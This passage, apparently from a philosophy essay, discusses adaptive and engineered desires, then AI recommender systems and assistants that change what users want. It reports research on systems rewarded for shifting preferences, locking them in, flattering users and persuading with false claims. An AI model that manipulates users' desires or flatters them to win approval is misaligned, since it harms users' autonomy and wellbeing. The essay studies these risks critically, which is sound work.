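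Khader, who writes about how development workers should respond to such preferences, keeps adaptation in her account but adds a standard of flourishing. She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that didn't support flourishing, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to examine it. An outsider who sees a woman refuse reading lessons can therefore at most suspect that her preference is inappropriately adaptive, and has to talk to her to find out. She may want to read but need the wages she earns in the evenings, when the class meets. Khader warns outsiders not to mistake a trade-off like this for a distorted desire. Trying to change the woman's values would be useless and insulting, because she needs a class at another time.

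A desire theorist who keeps Khader's last condition but drops the reference to flourishing can say that the woman would change her mind in a different setting, but not which setting is better for her. A literate newcomer might lose interest in books after twenty years in the village. To treat the first change as an improvement and the second as a loss, Khader needs her standard of flourishing, which doesn't come from either woman's desires.

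### Changing the desire instead of the world

The fox's case raises a more general puzzle. If a person's good is the fulfilment of her desires, we can improve her life either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives the example of Ann, who has a banana and would prefer an apple. Someone could give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. Preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is good if it maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, is neutral between the two.

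Sometimes changing the preference does seem right. Zinke imagines that Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Her parents might reasonably encourage an interest in painting or sport. But the same reasoning supports what Zinke calls the preference adjustment machine, which deletes a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will want it to be even. It seems that preference utilitarians must recommend the machine for everyone.

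*The Desire Machine* describes a similar device, a counterpart to Nozick's experience machine, which gives people only the illusion of getting what they want. The desire machine makes small changes to a person's brain so that he wants whatever actually happens. His desires are then really satisfied, and he enjoys this, so hedonists and desire theorists both seem to have to tell him to enter. But he also loses any reason to change anything and sinks into lethargy.

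The paper explains how ordinary reasoning leads to the machine. If we judge a change of desire by what the person wanted before it, almost every change looks like a mistake, including growing up, because a woman who no longer wants what she wanted at five does little to bring it about. If we judge the change by what she wants afterwards, a desire to take up woodworking beats a desire to go to Mars because it is easier to satisfy, and a desire for something that has already happened is easier still. Bykvist's diagonal is a way of judging lives by this second standard. It supported teaching the woman to read, but it also seems to support the machine, whose user would favour his life as strongly as anyone could.

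Some desire theorists would allow only changes that make a person's desires more coherent, and entering the machine is too abrupt to count as a coherent extension of what the man wanted before. *The Desire Machine* replies that a normal adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either, and that someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. The requirement also implies only that the man shouldn't enter. It is compatible with the claim that most people find hard to believe, that his life would go better if he did.

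The paper itself proposes that desires, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting. A fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and a desire is fitting when its object is desirable. What is desirable can vary between individuals. Dog food, for example, is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to well-being. The paper accepts that this theory is no longer purely subjective, since something other than a person's actual desires helps determine what is good for him.

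Even this concession may not be enough. The paper allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still do a person a little good. Suppose the man would otherwise have six satisfied desires, each with strength 5 and fittingness 0.8, for a total of 24. If the machine makes him want a million trivial facts, each with strength 5 but fittingness 0.001, his total is 5,000. The theorist could give trivial desires a value of exactly zero. But the machine would also make him want every cured illness and every peace treaty, and those desires seem entirely fitting. He still lacks a life of his own projects, but a theorist who says that this is why the machine is bad for him is moving toward an objective list theory.

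### Faith and the pill

Less drastic replacements cause trouble too. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, discusses Dorsey's case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests and become one, or take a pill that permanently replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot. Either way she gets what she wants, so a desire theorist seems committed to saying that, as far as her own good is concerned, she should be neutral between them. Yet most people think she should take the tests. Philosophers call this the problem of prudential neutrality.

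Dorsey's solution is to say that Faith's reasons depend on what she wants now, not on how well off each option would leave her, and she doesn't now want to be a pilot. On his view, no one can have a prudential reason to change what is good for her by changing her desires. Yu finds this too strict. A man who badly wants to be taller but can't change his height seems to have a good reason to stop wanting it. So does someone with no musical talent who is set on becoming a violinist but would be happy as an engineer.

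Yu's own reply is that the description of Faith leaves out some of her desires. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, and to have a meaningful life. If her ambition has a strength of 5 and one of these hidden desires has a strength of 3, the tests satisfy both and score 8. The pill satisfies the new desire to be a pilot but frustrates the hidden one, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2. Yu thinks that if Faith had no hidden desires, she really should be neutral, like a small child who could either get the chocolate ice cream she wants or come to want vanilla and get that.

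This is convincing for the pill as Dorsey describes it, but a more thorough pill causes problems for it. Yu considers one that also gives Faith a "counter-desire" of strength 3 to have her ambition removed. The pill then scores 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. Yu accepts that a counter-desire of strength 6 would produce a tie. But these sums hold only if the hidden desire survives alongside its opposite. If the pill removed it and left only a counter-desire of strength 3, the score would be 5 + 3 = 8, and Faith would again have no reason to prefer the tests, apart from whatever frustration she felt before the pill took effect. Zinke makes a similar point about the adjustment machine. A person may want nobody to interfere with her preferences, but the machine can change that preference first.

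### Desires created in order to satisfy them

Fehige denies that creating a desire and then satisfying it does anyone any good. He imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. She has a new satisfied desire but seems no better off. On his view, having a satisfied desire is neither better nor worse than having no desire, while having a frustrated one is worse. This implies that Parfit's addict gains nothing from 14,600 injections, and that the offer is bad for him because his daily wish not to be addicted is frustrated.

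The view explains why nobody has a reason to make Ann care about fish. It does much worse with desires that someone removes. If a satisfied desire counts for 0, becoming an astronaut scores 0 for Faith, and so does the pill, unless she has hidden desires. The desire machine would leave its user with no frustrated desires, the best possible score, which hardly any ordinary life could match. And if the woman who can't read has no desire that reading would serve, then on this view she has lost nothing. A theorist could count a deleted desire as permanently frustrated, but would then have to explain why the skydiver's lapsed wish to jump isn't permanently frustrated too.

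### Reshaping other people's desires

A desire theorist could think that the pill would benefit Faith and still hold that nobody may slip it into her coffee. But people who reshape someone else's desires often claim to be acting for that person's good, and some of the replies would support that claim.

Anyone who simply adds up satisfied desires has to accept replacing a person's desires whenever the new ones are easier to satisfy. Yu's reply counts against this only if the person's hidden desires remain in place. Fehige's view gives no reason to implant a desire but a strong reason to remove one that will go unfulfilled, so a village that stamped out its daughters' wish to read before refusing them a school would have spared them some frustration. A view based on fitting desires would condemn the village if reading is desirable for the girls. It would equally support teachers who wanted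 to make the woman long for books against her present wishes, and much would then depend on whether the teachers were right about what is desirable for her. Bruckner's test would allow a change that she endorsed on reflection, even if the person who changed her preference had also taught her how to reflect.

Rules that give priority to existing desires offer more protection. Zinke considers a principle of satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when they cannot be satisfied. It would let Ann's parents steer her away from pop music but would forbid the machine. Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians can justify it, because the natural reasons for it appeal to a person's autonomy or identity, and on their theory only satisfaction has value. Dorsey's view is stricter, since it implies that nobody can change Faith's ambition for her own good. But both rules also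 protect the woman's aversion to reading once she has it. Neither gives much guidance on how her village should bring up a newborn girl, who has no desires about reading yet.

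## A recommender system that changes what its users want

A recommender system is software that decides which videos or articles each user sees. Unlike the villagers who discourage a girl from reading, the company that runs it keeps a daily record of how satisfied each user is and uses that record to choose what to show next. The company relies mostly on revealed preferences, such as clicks and viewing time. Companies that build AI assistants also use stated preferences, collected by asking people to rate or compare answers. In both cases, what a user sees can change the preferences the company measures later.

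*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Here she resembles Parfit's Russian, who also tried to bind his later self. But in a second version, the assistant caused the change. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up happy with her diet and approves of how the assistant treated her, although she would have been horrified at the start.

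### A reward function that can change

Developers often train recommender systems by reinforcement learning, which makes software more likely to repeat actions that earn a high reward. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number that is supposed to reflect how much the user wants it. Developers normally assume that this function stays fixed.

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", written θ, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. An action by the system can change the person's situation, her cognitive state, or both. The same action may therefore be worth 5 to her on Monday and −5 on Friday, and the system's earlier actions may have caused the change.

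A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which reward function counts. The man choosing between Oxford and Sweden had the same problem, but he was making the choice himself, whereas here the software helps determine which person the user becomes.

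In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. Seeing some turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best under both his original reward function and his later one.

### Two evenings of news or clips

A smaller hypothetical example, not from the paper, shows how much depends on the choice of reward function. A user values an evening of news at 5 and an evening of outrage clips at 3. After one evening of clips, she values clips at 9 and still values news at 5. The system chooses what to show her for two evenings.

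| Desires used for scoring | News both evenings | Clips both evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Those she starts with | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Those each policy leaves her with | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

Clips win by the first and third methods, and news wins by the second. Showing one evening of each never wins.

The first method is how a concurrentist would score the evenings if the user had no other desires, but she probably has some. Suppose she also wants, with a strength of 2, to be calm when she puts her children to bed, and clips frustrate this desire both times. The total for clips falls to 12 − 4 = 8, and news scores higher. A company that records only clicks would miss this. So part of the problem is that viewing data measure people's desires poorly, which a desire theorist can admit without giving up the theory. The rest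 of the problem remains, because the clips might also make her stop caring about being calm.

### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use versions of all three methods, usually without having chosen between them. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning typically count each click as it happens, so they score every moment by the desires the user has then. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100 because he hates it, and each later one scores 100. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist therefore gives a positive total from the third video onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions. If the changed person would give higher average rewards than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing her.

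Scoring by final desires is worse in this respect, because it ignores what the person wanted before. Carroll and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate answers after reading them. People may rate an answer highly because it is useful, but also because it flatters them or hides its mistakes. In the example of the news and clips, a system scored by final desires would choose clips even if it had only one evening, since she would rate that evening at 9 afterwards.

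Scoring by initial desires can reward the system for keeping them fixed, though it seems safer because the system apparently gains nothing by changing them. Developers do something like this when they build a model of what a person wants and then train a system to satisfy that model. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they build the model, the system scores best by keeping him one and winning him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that might keep encouraging a man's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when it learned his preferences.

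A system can even move someone away from the desires it is trying to satisfy. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If his initial desires are the standard, the assistant should keep encouraging him however miserable he becomes.

These cases are invented, and the match between each training method and each way of scoring depends on simplifications. They show that common methods can reward unwanted influence or lock preferences in, but not that any particular product does so. The model's definition of a cognitive state also includes beliefs and emotions, so a system could change someone's reward function by teaching her a fact, without changing what she wants for its own sake.

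### Have real systems changed what people want?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with chatbots that act like friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. Warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while cold versions were formal and distant.

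At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who had used the warm versions still ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The warm versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month.

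The results look more like the separation of "wanting" from "liking" that Berridge found in addiction than like lonely people learning that a chatbot provides company they already wanted. If such learning, which requires no change in intrinsic desire, explained all of the extra demand, people should have felt increasingly well understood, but they felt less understood as the weeks passed. On Heathwood's theory, which counts only what really appeals to people, conversations with the warm versions were losing value while demand for them was rising. The evidence is limited, since Kirk and colleagues measured intentions at the end of the month and didn't check whether they lasted. They also didn't test a commercial product, although they estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm by the standard of their experiment.

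Flattery from an AI seems to have changed where people want to go for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with an assigned AI for three weeks or use none. One version agreed with whatever they thought, another was neutral, and a third challenged them. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The flattering group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent as much time with other people as before.

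This may be a change of means rather than ends. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for more than half of the shift. A woman who has always wanted someone to understand her may have found what seems an easier way to get it, like the buyer who changes toothpaste but still wants healthy teeth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows changes in belief even more clearly. After live conversations about a conflict, users of a flattering AI were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again.

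An assistant that remembers its user may flatter her more. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving a model a stored profile of the user tended to make it more agreeable, by 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that extracting and storing memories increases flattery more than giving the model the old conversations. Neither paper measured whether users' desires changed. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect on people and found that letting the model remember earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

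Records of ordinary use are less alarming, but they are hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. It distinguished between distorted beliefs, value judgements that don't reflect a person's own values, and actions that go against those values. It found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and immediately regretted it.

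Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in this sample of a user's value judgements becoming distorted. But they examined each conversation separately, so they could detect such a change only if the user mentioned it before the conversation ended. A woman whose ambitions shifted over a year of daily advice would look normal in every conversation.

Persuasion experiments have followed people for longer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, extended with a follow-up in September) compared AI models with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and others. Right after a conversation about a political issue, the AI had moved people's attitudes by 12.9 points out of 100 and the human persuaders by 7.3. Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In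 a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

People's attitudes probably changed largely because their beliefs did. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Someone who supports a policy because she now believes it will save lives may have cared about saving lives all along. The donations were a change in behaviour, but the effect disappeared, so they give little reason to think people came to care more about the charity.

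Behaviour can also change for longer without any change in desire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. People used the platform more even after the campaign ended. The paper attributes much of the increase to the recommender system, which had learned from their behaviour during the campaign and was choosing different content for them. Someone who saw only the clicks could have mistaken the system's improvement at serving people's existing tastes for a change in those tastes.

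These studies give good evidence that AI systems change what people believe and do, and some evidence that they change what people want over a few weeks. None shows a lasting change in anyone's deepest desires. Such a change would be hard to detect even if it were common, because broad values change slowly and with a lot of random variation, and few people now live without the technology long enough to serve as a comparison.

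### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system's behaviour. The table applies them to the two evenings, assuming that without the system the user would read the news and keep her present tastes.

| Objective | Desires used for scoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those of each moment | Clips |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | News |
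| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | News |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | News |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, with no planning beyond one step | News |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer treats as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below having no system | News |

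Most of the objectives on the list seem to give the right answer about outrage. But suppose the alternative to news is piano practice, which she values at 3 before trying it and at 9 afterwards. The numbers are the same, so the five objectives that kept her from outrage also keep her from the piano. As Carroll and colleagues point out, changing only the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so we can't tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that judging an AI only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want.

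### Penalising change

A developer could subtract points whenever a system changes what someone wants, but the penalty needed grows with the length of time considered. Over two evenings, clips beat news by 2 points if each moment is scored by the desires the user has then, so a one-time penalty of 3 would be enough to make news score higher. Over thirty evenings, clips score 3 + 29 × 9 = 264 and news scores 150, so the penalty would have to exceed 114. A penalty that works over a weekend may therefore be too small for a company that hopes to keep its users for years.

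Forbidding influence altogether avoids the calculation, but in most of the cases that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy left is to do nothing. A language tutor or a therapy chatbot would be useless if it could never change how its users saw things. A developer could instead compare people with how they would have changed on their own, but would then have to know what those changes would have been. By that standard, the system could also serve the new tastes of a man who was going to drift into conspiracy theories anyway.

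Stopping a system from planning ahead gives up less. A system that considers one evening at a time won't choose a 3 tonight to get a 9 tomorrow, which rules out slow manipulation. But a short horizon encourages tricks like clickbait, which gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later. That was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead, though longer planning encourages slow manipulation again.

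### Asking people whether they approve

Developers could instead ask people whether they endorse what a system has done to them. The quick ratings they already collect are a poor substitute. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average.

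Approval also depends on whether people can notice the damage. In the same ratings, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were unusually pleased, while those who had acted against their values were unusually displeased. The second result is partly due to the method, because the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign of such actions. Still, the ratings suggest that asking people whether they approve is a better way to detect a message someone regrets sending than a false belief she now holds.

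Waiting a few weeks before asking would help with flattery, since Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of the warm chatbots faded. It would not help with Alice, who has come to approve of her assistant by the time anyone asks. A developer could also ask her beforehand, and allow a change only if she approved of it both times. This would permit piano lessons for anyone who hoped to learn to love the piano, but it would exclude tastes that people didn't foresee acquiring, since they couldn't have approved of them in advance.

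The ParetoUD objective is a stricter version of the same idea. It requires every reward function the person could come to have to score the policy at least as high as having no system. The result depends on what the user would do without the system. If she would read the news, clips are ruled out, because two evenings of clips score 6 by her initial desires and two evenings of news score 10. If she would stare at a wall, which scores 0, clips are allowed, because they score 6 by her initial desires and 18 by her later ones. News is also allowed, because it scores 10 by both, and the objective doesn't rank either option above the other.

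Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model also does not explicitly include preferences about being changed. The user might accept that she would enjoy the clips and still not want a company to turn her into someone who enjoys them, just as Faith may not want a pill to replace her ambition. A developer could ask her about this directly, but would have to do so before the system could change her answer.

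### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious aim for a very powerful AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal resembles Railton's ideal adviser, but it concerns what an AI should do rather than what is good for one person.

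For a single user, the idea has an advantage over counting clicks. If she would value outrage clips at 1 after seeing clearly what they do to her, the system should show her the news, no matter how much she comes to crave the clips. Her craving no longer raises their score, so the system has less to gain by making her crave them.

Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a privileged reward, because it treats one set of desires as correct. They object that someone has to decide which set that is, and Derek's case shows that pursuing it can still move a person's actual desires away from it. Philosophers' doubts about ideal advisers also apply, including the worry that two equally well-informed versions of a person might disagree. Yudkowsky's condition that the AI act only where wishes agree would avoid some of these conflicts, but it gives no guidance on the rest.

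Developers also face a practical problem that Railton didn't. Water is good for Lonnie whether or not anyone consults Lonnie-Plus, but a developer who wants software to follow a user's extrapolated wishes has to estimate them, probably from the user's behaviour. If the software has already shaped that behaviour, the estimate will reflect the software's influence. A company also has an incentive to conclude that a fully informed user would want more of its product.

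### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They accept that an AI might reasonably try to satisfy the preferences a person would have with more information. This helps when people change their minds because they have learnt something, but not when their values change for other reasons, since the new values needn't be better informed. They find it far from clear how anyone could put coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

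They propose that an AI should meet the standards of the role it performs, so a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. It shouldn't assume it knows what a user wants. When she faces a hard choice, it should help her understand the options without steering her towards one. It should respect her values and let them develop, but not manipulate them. It should also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

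On this view, a developer doesn't have to know whether the philosopher or the fiddler has the better life. A good careers adviser can help the man choose between Oxford and Sweden without knowing that either. She tells him what the jobs are like, introduces him to people who have made similar moves, and doesn't exaggerate Sweden's appeal for the sake of a commission. People can often recognise bad help even when they can't say what the best outcome would be. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

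The proposal is also closer to current practice than it sounds. Developers often ask people who rate a chatbot's answers whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not which ones they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these ratings are therefore evidence about standards for a role. But good standards don't guarantee that training will enforce them. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to invite an AI to take over a user's judgement, choosing the answers this model ranked highest had little effect on that behaviour.

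Someone also has to decide what the standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that decision to society as a whole, but *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that societies change their values too, as culture drifts and new generations replace old ones. If AI systems influence those changes, a society could come to approve of assistants that its members would once have found intrusive, which would repeat the problem of Alice and her fast food on a larger scale.

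The hardest standard to apply is the one that allows a user's values to develop without manipulation. Some violations are clear, such as lying to her or hiding the purpose of a recommendation. But a system could also change her tastes by showing her only true stories that she chose to read. To judge whether it had manipulated her, a developer would need a view about which changes of desire are legitimate, and neither her old desires nor her new ones can provide it. Khader needed a standard of flourishing to decide whether a change in the village woman's wishes was an improvement. A developer doesn't need one to adopt a rule against deceiving users, because that rule protects someone who wants outrage clips as well as someone who wants news, but the rule can't determine which of the two the system should recommend.
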